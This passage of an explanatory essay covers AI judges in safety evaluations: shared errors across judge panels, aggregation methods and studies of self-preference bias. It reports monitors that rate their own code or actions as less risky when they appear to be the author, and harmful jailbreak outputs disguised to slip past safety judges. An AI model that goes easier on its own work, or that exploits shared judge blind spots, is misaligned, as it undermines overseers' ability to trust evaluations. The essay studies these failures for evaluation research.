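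Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous, with 90.9% of those items right compared with 63.1% of the rest.

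By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine judges. Kohli takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models. But the comparison favours people, because their majority defines the correct answer. If most annotators misread a sentence, their shared mistake becomes the gold label, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is marked wrong.

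### Shared errors that a contradiction can reveal

Measuring these correlations requires knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how much shared error an evaluator can find without those answers. The study had 15 openly downloadable models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true, then compared the models in pairs.

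They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. In a safety test, the equivalent would be the share of harmful answers that two judges both pass. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the first judge accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

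Replacing the second judge with a more unusual one may not help. If the new judge accepts 15% of false claims but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first judge's, the two will wrongly agree on about 2.6% of false claims. The new judge's extra mistakes offset the benefit of the lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some of this overlap without labels by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and an evaluator can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

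In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the evaluator can certify six shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues call this number the consistency floor because the real number cannot be lower. The evaluator cannot detect the other four errors, because in those pairs both models reject the true claim. If both wrongly say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, each is consistent and they agree, as they would if they were right. No calculation on the verdicts alone can tell these cases apart, so the method gives a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum.

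How much of the false agreement the floor accounts for depends on the kind of errors the models make. The models tended to say "yes" too often, which produces many contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

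They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. The probes were also more self-consistent, which made their remaining errors harder to detect. Training a judge to be consistent could have the same drawback, since it removes contradictions whether or not it removes mistakes.

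An evaluator of harm could ask each judge, in separate runs, whether an answer is safe to follow and whether it is unsafe to follow. If two judges answer yes to both questions, they have probably made a shared error. But this inference holds only if exactly one of the two claims is true. Sensible people may differ on whether advice to put retirement savings into one stock is safe to follow, so answering yes to both could fairly reflect the ambiguity. The method is better suited to factual questions, such as whether a stated dose is above or below the recommended limit.

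### Mixing companies and designs

Running one model several times improves accuracy very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The researchers could predict the accuracy of such juries to within two percentage points once they included the correlation between errors. When they assumed the errors were independent, their predictions were typically off by eight or nine points.

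The usual remedy for shared errors is to use judges from different model families, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

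*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. A judge from a new family therefore added more than a new prompt for an existing judge. Even so, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower correlation between models from different families need not mean fewer shared mistakes. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. According to the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation removes about one percentage point at most. False agreement between individual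 pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how many errors they share.

Using a judge with a different design may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning, with three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven benchmarks with human labels. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%, but that model is a modified Qwen language model, so it is a weaker test of whether a new design helps.

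Some of these shared departures from the labels may not be mistakes. On six of the seven sets of graded items, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the instructions didn't state. AI judges of harm could likewise all be stricter than a group of human annotators, and it might not be clear who is right.

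### Better than the average judge

Panels can still be useful. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli argues that this doesn't conflict with the later result, in which the best judge matched or beat the panel, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge. Kohli's own figures support this, since the panel scored 72.0% on MNLI while the nine judges averaged 67.5%, which is the score to expect from a judge picked at random.

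An evaluator without labels cannot know which judge is best. In *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labels, the correlation between each of four candidate judges and the benchmark scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.31, and the best judge changed with the task. A panel keeps the evaluator from relying entirely on the worst judge. Once labels are available, this advantage can disappear. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-judge panel from its five strongest small models, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, beat each of its members despite its low number of effective votes.

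It is less clear how to choose the panel's members. *CoEval* recommends keeping judges that agree with one another, because adding judges with lower agreement reduced the panel's reliability from 0.70 to 0.40. This removes judges that answer at random, but it may also remove the only judge that doesn't share the others' mistake. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) supports almost the opposite approach. On one dataset, panels of the most accurate judges had an effective size of less than two. One of the paper's selection rules improved such panels by replacing judges ranked in the top six with judges ranked 15th or lower that overlapped less with the rest. Ranking judges by accuracy requires labels, so this advice is hardest to follow when labels are scarce, which is also when evaluators most need it.

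### Correcting for what the judges share

An evaluator can also keep the same panel and combine its votes differently. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, and separately tried weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel's performance and that predicted for a panel of independent judges. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

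*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from modelling the shared influences directly. It assumes that a judge's score reflects the quality of the answer, influences that affect several judges at once (such as a liking for long answers), and the judge's own noise. The method infers a few hidden factors from the way scores from many judges rise and fall together. It normally treats the factor with the strongest influence across judges as quality, and combines the scores accordingly.

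Across 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges, the largest reduction in error was 26.8% compared with majority voting. On the same dataset, the reduction was only 9% compared with a plain average. Much of the 26.8% therefore comes from majority voting combining numerical scores poorly.

Two of the datasets bear directly on harm. In one, the judges decided whether online comments were toxic, and in the other they chose the safer of two answers. The table shows how often each method matched the labels:

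| Method | Toxic or not | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| MACE, another older method | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| CARE, version for discrete verdicts | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| CARE, version for continuous scores | 77.8% | 69.0% |

The version of CARE for discrete verdicts improved on majority voting in both cases. But an older method did about as well on the second dataset, and the version of CARE that did best on toxicity did slightly worse than a majority vote on safety. Without labels, an evaluator could not have known which method to trust for each task.

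CARE's 26.8% and Kohli's 11% also measure different things. Zhao and colleagues report the share of the total error that was removed, while Kohli reports the share of the gap between a real panel and a hypothetical panel of independent judges that was closed. On AlphaNLI, for example, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap and removed 7% of the errors. On toxicity, the discrete version of CARE removed 19% of the errors, and Dawid-Skene removed 14%. CARE therefore seems to be a real but modest improvement.

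Kohli did not test CARE, but argues that methods like it face the same limit as the others because errors are almost as correlated between model families as within them. This argument isn't decisive, because CARE might still separate a bias toward long answers from quality even if the bias affected every family equally.

The greater risk is that CARE, like latent class estimation, mistakes a shared bias for quality. If alarming words influence every judge more than actual danger does, the method will favor the judges that react to them most. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the factor that reflects quality where this is a risk. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that such corrections fail without visible signs if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases.

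Evidence from outside the panel can help more than another opinion, but it needs enough weight in the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven judges score computer code and replaced one judge's vote with the result of a verification check. One vote can change the outcome only when the judges split four to three, and just 199 of the panel's 569 errors occurred on close votes. Similarly, if a program that looks up drug doses had one of seven votes and found a dangerous dose that the six judges had missed, it would lose six to one. *JuryProbe* (2026) avoids this problem by sending some claims to be checked against evidence instead of leaving the decision to the panel. It does this when its judges accept a factual claim of a kind they tend to get wrong together.

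### Panels that judged harm

Kohli tested judges on the meaning of sentences and preferences between answers, and Gorbett and colleagues tested theirs on factual claims, so applying their numbers to harm is an inference. Judges' errors about harm could be even more alike, because developers train most chatbots to refuse similar requests, or less alike, because companies set different limits on what to refuse. A few studies have tested panels on harm directly, but none reports an effective number of votes.

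*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI judges on 64 chatbot replies to messages written as if by people with psychosis. Each judge answered seven yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion. Agreement with two human raters' joint verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model, 0.56 for a Kimi model and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. As in Kohli's study, the panel did better than the average judge (0.66) and about as well as the best.

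The panel's success depended heavily on the question. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. The second question calls for much more judgement. The sample was small and the human raters had no clinical training, so these figures are only a rough guide.

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) found a case where averaging judges' scores would do harm. Three judges scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the relevant messages as failures in handling a crisis, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. Gemini's scores for crisis handling were on average 1.89 points higher than a psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5.

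Averaging the judges' scores passes part of one judge's leniency on to the final score. If two judges give a dangerous reply 1 out of 5 and the third gives it 5, the average is 2.3, which may be enough to pass. A majority vote would still fail the reply, but not if two of the three judges were lenient. The evidence about which scores were right comes from 173 messages rated by one psychologist, who had helped design the test. Keeman and Keeman are also promoting a judge of their own.

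A Gemini model was the best judge in the first study, and a different Gemini model was the most lenient in the second. The tasks also differed, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a judge of harm by its maker's reputation.

The tests of jailbreaks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* give the clearest evidence of shared error. One safety judge assessed 54% of all outputs correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong. Another judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. Part of this shared error could come from a common tendency to flag too much or too little, which a different threshold might correct. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, as the averages had no clear relation to human ratings. The outputs tested were unusually difficult ones that another judge had already flagged.

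The voting rule matters too, because missing a harmful answer is often worse than raising a false alarm. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses a panel designed to minimise the number of harmful answers that pass as safe. One way to do this is to count an answer as harmful if any judge flags it. Suppose three independent judges each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. A majority vote catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. Acting on any single flag catches 99% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 27% of the safe ones.

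If a tenth of the harmful answers are disguised well enough to look harmless to all three judges, as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot, acting on any single flag catches 92% of the harmful answers. That figure overstates how well the judges recognize harm, because they catch disguised answers only through the random flags they also give to safe ones. About nine in ten of the harmful answers they miss are disguised.

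## AI judges that grade their own model family

A judge can share errors with the model it grades as well as with other judges. This risk is greatest when the judge and the graded model are the same model or come from the same company. In Anthropic's audit, for example, an older Claude model scored newer ones.

A judge that prefers its own answers shows self-preference bias only if it overrates them, because a good model often writes the better answer. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own, and prefers its own in 70. This 70% win rate doesn't show whether the judge is biased. It has shown no bias if its answers were better in those 70 pairs, but if they were better in only 50 of the 100, it wrongly preferred its own at least 20 times.

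### Justified and unjustified preference

To tell the two apart, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, exam questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven openly downloadable models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

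The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such comparisons. If the judge prefers its own answer in all 960, and also in 34 of the other 40, then 97% of its preferences for itself are correct, but it has caught at most six of its 40 mistakes.

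### Recognition, familiarity and repeated mistakes

By 2023, researchers were reporting that chatbots favoured their own answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. This suggested that AI judges favour their own writing because they recognise it.

Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed a different cause in the same year. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the text it writes consists largely of words it gave a high probability. If judges reward predictable text, they will favour their own answers even without recognising them, and will also favour answers from other sources written in a similar style.

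A judge may also repeat a mistake it made when it wrote the answer. A model that has learned the wrong dose for a drug may write that dose in an answer and later mark the answer as correct. It would also accept that dose in anyone else's answer, so hiding the author's name would not help.

### A ratio of 20 and an accuracy of 97%

Many harm rubrics consist of yes/no questions about a single answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether such narrow questions leave room for favouritism. Each of 12 models from five families wrote answers and judged those of all 12. On two benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdict: IFEval, which gives instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which sets programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, the judge had to predict whether code would pass each test.

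They measured self-preference with a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that passes half of each model's failures also has a ratio of 1, because it treats all models alike.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The counts explain how:

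| Author of the code | Tests the code failed | Failures that GPT-5 passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 128 | 38.0% |
| Ten unrelated models | 17,722 | 252 | 1.9% (average per model) |

GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts, so the 128 mistakes in its own favour were only 0.2% of them. Removing those mistakes would hardly change its accuracy, which mostly reflects how well it judged other models' code.

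The effect on GPT-5's own score is larger, but much smaller than a ratio of 20 might suggest. Its code passed 94.1% of the tests. If GPT-5 never judged a passing result to be a failure, its verdicts would raise that score to 96.3%. An unrelated model with 850 failures would gain only about 0.3 points, so GPT-5 would have an advantage of about two points. That could reverse the order of two leading models, but not hide a large difference.

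Strong models also tend to make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 250 tests and is imprecise, but both are clearly above 1. This control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle.

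GPT-5 was an extreme case. The other judges' ratios on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.83 to 5.97. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the proposed causes on the nine openly downloadable models. They asked each judge whether it had written each output. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits the recognition theory, although a judge might also be more likely to say it wrote code that looks correct to it. Familiarity explained less, since the ratio on programming was only 1.48 even among the outputs most predictable to the judge.

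HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can grade it, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five AI judges, one from each model family, as the reference. Compared with how it scored models in general, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The other ten judges shifted their own scores by less than three points, and five of those ten lowered them.

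The 10.9 points come from one of the least accurate judges in the study, which few evaluators would choose to grade medical advice, so GPT-5's 4.6 points are more worrying in practice. The bias also seemed stronger on some topics, including whether a reply sent the user to emergency care when needed, which is close to what a harm score should measure.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

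A judge that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses between its own wrong answer and a right one, it will choose its own about half the time, and researchers who count those choices will report self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such guesses account for most of the self-preference reported in earlier studies.

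Their test starts from questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and ask the judge to choose again:

surplus = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

On exam questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, but the surplus was 0.3 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points. Almost all of Llama's apparent bias came from a general inability to judge those questions, while nearly a third of Qwen's depended on Qwen having written the answer.

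Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. The control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. The 89.6% is an average of the percentage reductions in the results table, although the conference summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes it as a share of reported instances. Some reductions exceed 100% because some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

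Weak and strong judges also differed, which the average does not show. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest tested, kept between 31% and 40% of its measured bias on mathematics, exam questions and programming, though the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions. The overall results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The remaining bias therefore does not seem to come only from judges repeating their own mistakes.

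Pombal and colleagues' results look much worse for AI judges, but the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. The ratio already includes a comparison with other models' failures. With a ratio of R, a share of 1 − 1/R of the judge's leniency towards itself is left after that comparison, which makes the ratio roughly comparable with Roytburg and colleagues' average of 10.4%:

| Judge and task | Ratio | Share left after the comparison |
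|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, following instructions | 1.08 | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, following instructions | 1.12 | 11% |
| GPT-5, medical conversations | 1.54 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming | 1.78 | 44% |
| GPT-5, programming | 20.15 | 95% |

The studies agree well on instruction following. Gemma 3 27B passed 95% of its own failures, but it also passed 88% of other models' failures, so most of its leniency was not specific to its own output.

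The two studies' results conflict on programming. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed at least 60% of every judge's measured bias, while a similar comparison based on Pombal and colleagues' study leaves almost all of GPT-5's bias in place. The studies tested different models on different problems, and most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges were older and weaker. Roytburg and colleagues had judges choose between two answers, while Pombal and colleagues had them assess one answer at a time.

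Both results are probably right for the judges tested. A weak judge also misses other models' mistakes, so missing its own doesn't stand out. GPT-5 caught 98% of unrelated models' failures, so its misses on its own failures are noticeable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern on IFEval. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, although the uncertainty ranges of the two ratios overlap.

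However, more capable models aren't always more biased. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.83 on programming, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93 on medical conversations. Roytburg and colleagues write that their control "complements rather than contradicts prior findings". An evaluator can't assume that either 20 or 10.4% is typical of a new judge.

### The same text with a different author

An evaluator can test one part of self-preference without knowing which answers are right, by keeping the answers the same and changing only who the judge is told wrote them. Regnault's test of thermometers similarly did not require knowing the true temperature.

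*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in August with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To keep writing style out of the experiment, the researchers had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated each other's selections on scales from 1 to 7.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but other judges also scored many of those selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, though the average effect was not significant in a further analysis that let the bias vary between judges.

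The researchers then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

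For safety judgements, the structure of the conversation seems to matter more than an explicit label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how correct or risky an action was, such as a change to computer code. The models often rated an action as less risky when the question followed it in the same conversation than when the question came in a fresh one. Asking in the same conversation implied that the model had taken the action itself. This lowered some ratings from near the top of the scale to the bottom, while reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

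The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 distinguished its own working code from its faulty code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). Its AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the conversation implied that GPT-5 was the author. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code in the same conversational formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' work would therefore have missed the problem.

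Explicitly stating who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect may be similar in size to the one Chae and colleagues found, though the two results seem to conflict. Their shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of explicit labels weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of the conversation.

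### Choosing a reference for the bias

Changing the apparent author shows how much a judge responds to attribution, but not whether it overrates its own style or repeats its own mistakes. Measuring those requires comparing its ratings with the ratings the answers deserved. A program can check whether code passes a test, but it usually can't decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The reference ratings then have to come from people or other AI judges, who both make errors that could look like bias or hide it.

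Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people. Nine models answered 596 questions and summarisation tasks and also judged the results, and three trained raters scored every answer. The researchers then fitted a formula of this kind:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + b × human score + s (if the answer is its own) + f (if it comes from a relative)

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-preference, giving their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also showed family bias, favouring other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers than on others'. The effects were small in absolute terms, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

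The human ratings were not very reliable, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. Noise in the reference can make a fair judge look biased. If one model's answers are really better by 0.10 points but noisy human ratings show only half of that gap, a judge that measures the full gap will seem to favour that model by 0.05 points. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left out potentially harmful requests, so their results are only indirect evidence about harm scores.

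AI judges used in place of people may have the bias under study. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that simply replacing human scores with AI scores "would introduce circularity". In a further check, they used judges from one model family as the reference for the others and removed that family's own answers and verdicts from the comparison. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves.

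A panel of judges can hide this bias, as it did in the HealthBench experiment. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had one of the five votes that decided the correct verdict. When the other four judges split evenly, its verdict counted as the correct one. Measured against this panel, its ratio was 1.00, which suggests no self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues removed its family from the panel, the ratio rose to 1.26. The ratio for GPT-5, which belongs to the same family but had no vote, rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratios of most other judges barely changed, so the size of the distortion is hard to predict.

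Roytburg and colleagues' test on news summaries may have a similar weakness. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not favour their own inferior summaries over other models' inferior summaries, but relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior. A preference shared by OpenAI's models could have affected both the labels and the judgements. This weakness doesn't apply to their results on mathematics, exam questions and programming, where the correct answers came from answer keys and programs.

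Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference bias without a human gold standard. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, then checked whether a judge chose its own answer more often than expected. Scoring the answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scorers.

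Suppose GPT-5-Chat overrates answers from other GPT models by half a point. This raises the average of the two scores by a quarter of a point, so a GPT answer that is slightly worse than a competitor's can count as equal to it. A GPT judge with the same preference will rate the two equally, choose its own answer half the time and appear unbiased. A fair GPT judge will choose the competitor's better answer and appear biased against itself.

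The scores were also imprecise. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for treating two answers as equal. Yang and colleagues checked their method against three human experts, who agreed with it on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. This supports the method reasonably well overall, but an overall agreement rate could hide a bias towards one family, as GPT-5's 97% accuracy did.

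### Reducing the bias in harm scores

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one family only for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Models from different companies can also be related, because developers train models on the outputs of other companies' models. Dawei Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges can favour models trained on data the judges produced.

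Switching judges can also reduce accuracy. Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference on programming, but only 65% of its verdicts were right, compared with 97% for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5 with Qwen would remove an advantage of about two points but produce many more wrong verdicts.

If every model in a comparison comes from the judge's own family, a bias of equal size towards all of them cancels out. This makes Anthropic's use of a Claude judge more defensible for comparing Claude models with each other than with competitors. But the bias may differ between models in the same family. On programming, GPT-5's ratio was 20 for its own code and 12 for code from GPT-oss-120B, so an older judge might favour whichever new model resembles it most.

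Evaluators should hide authorship by default because it takes very little effort. They can remove labels and have the judge read each output in a fresh conversation, which Khullar and colleagues describe as a relatively easy way to avoid the failures they found. But a judge can still recognise its own style or repeat its own mistakes. Paraphrasing the answers could disguise the style, but in an experiment by Eiras and colleagues, a change of style made some safety judges miss more harmful content.

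More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before judging. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with their stricter control, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased. Greater reasoning effort did not reduce GPT-5's ratio on IFEval.

A panel of judges from five families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2. The remaining bias is considerable, partly because judges from different families share some errors.

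An evaluator could use a matched control to test whether any of these remedies had worked. This would involve collecting answers to the same requests from the judge's own model and from unrelated models, then having people identify the harmful answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 30% of its own model's harmful answers and 10% of the others', it is more lenient toward its own model, which its overall accuracy might not reveal.

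The number of labels needed depends on the size of the bias. A few dozen harmful answers from each side would probably reveal a gap as large as GPT-5's on programming. Detecting a difference between 13% and 10% would take roughly 1,800 from each side, which are expensive to collect when most answers are safe. The evaluator can't reduce this cost by having people read only the answers the judge flagged, because the bias lies in the harmful answers it passed.

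## Planted signals in gravitational-wave detectors and safety audits

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Physicists searched for them for almost fifty years without a confirmed example, so they planted artificial signals and tested whether the detector and its analysts found them. Evaluators can test an AI judge of harm, or a whole safety audit, in a similar way. They need a known difference, like the one between the two paracetamol doses in the earlier example, and critics can dispute whether the artificial difference resembles the real one.

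### Joseph Weber's coincidences

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland used heavy metal bars as detectors. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate, but ordinary heat does too, so a jump in one bar is weak evidence of a wave. Weber therefore looked for simultaneous jumps in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory, about 1,000 km away. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) cites 17 significant coincidences in three months.

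Heat affects two distant bars independently, so an excess of coincidences suggests a common cause. Weber's monitors for earthquakes and electromagnetic disturbances showed no significant link to the events. In 1973 Physics Today noted a "very serious error" in Weber's statistics, but added that a correct analysis still left more coincidences than expected by chance.

Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* describes null results from IBM, Bell Labs and Moscow State University. A Glasgow group reported in *Search for Short Bursts of Gravitational Radiation* (1973) that short pulses were too rare to explain Weber's signals.

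A detector that finds nothing may be broken. James Levine and Richard Garwin of IBM addressed this by applying artificial pulses to their bar detector. According to *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz* (1973), they detected 60% of the pulses that had slightly more energy than their threshold. In nine days of observation, they recorded at most one natural pulse above that threshold. If ten waves with the same energy as those artificial pulses had struck the bar, the chance of detecting no more than one would have been about 0.2%. Their null result was therefore informative, if a real wave acts on the bar much as an artificial pulse does.

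### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, argued that experiments alone could not settle the dispute. He restates the argument in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018). Building such a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that an experiment was done well is that it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

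Weber could therefore say that the critics' detectors were inferior, while the critics could say that Weber was detecting noise. The detectors differed enough to make this plausible. The Bell Labs detector, for instance, was sensitive to waves at 710 Hz, and Weber's to waves at about 1,660 Hz. Franklin and Collins report that Collins had observed that other physicists criticised all but one of the six attempts to replicate Weber's work.

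The circle does not arise in every experiment. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build a type of laser. Everyone agreed that such a laser could work and that a working one could vaporise concrete, so everyone could tell when it worked. Some verdicts by AI judges are also easy to check. People will agree that a judge has failed if it approves working instructions for a bomb, but they will not all agree if it approves advice to put $40,000 of retirement savings into one stock.

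### Artificial pulses and real waves

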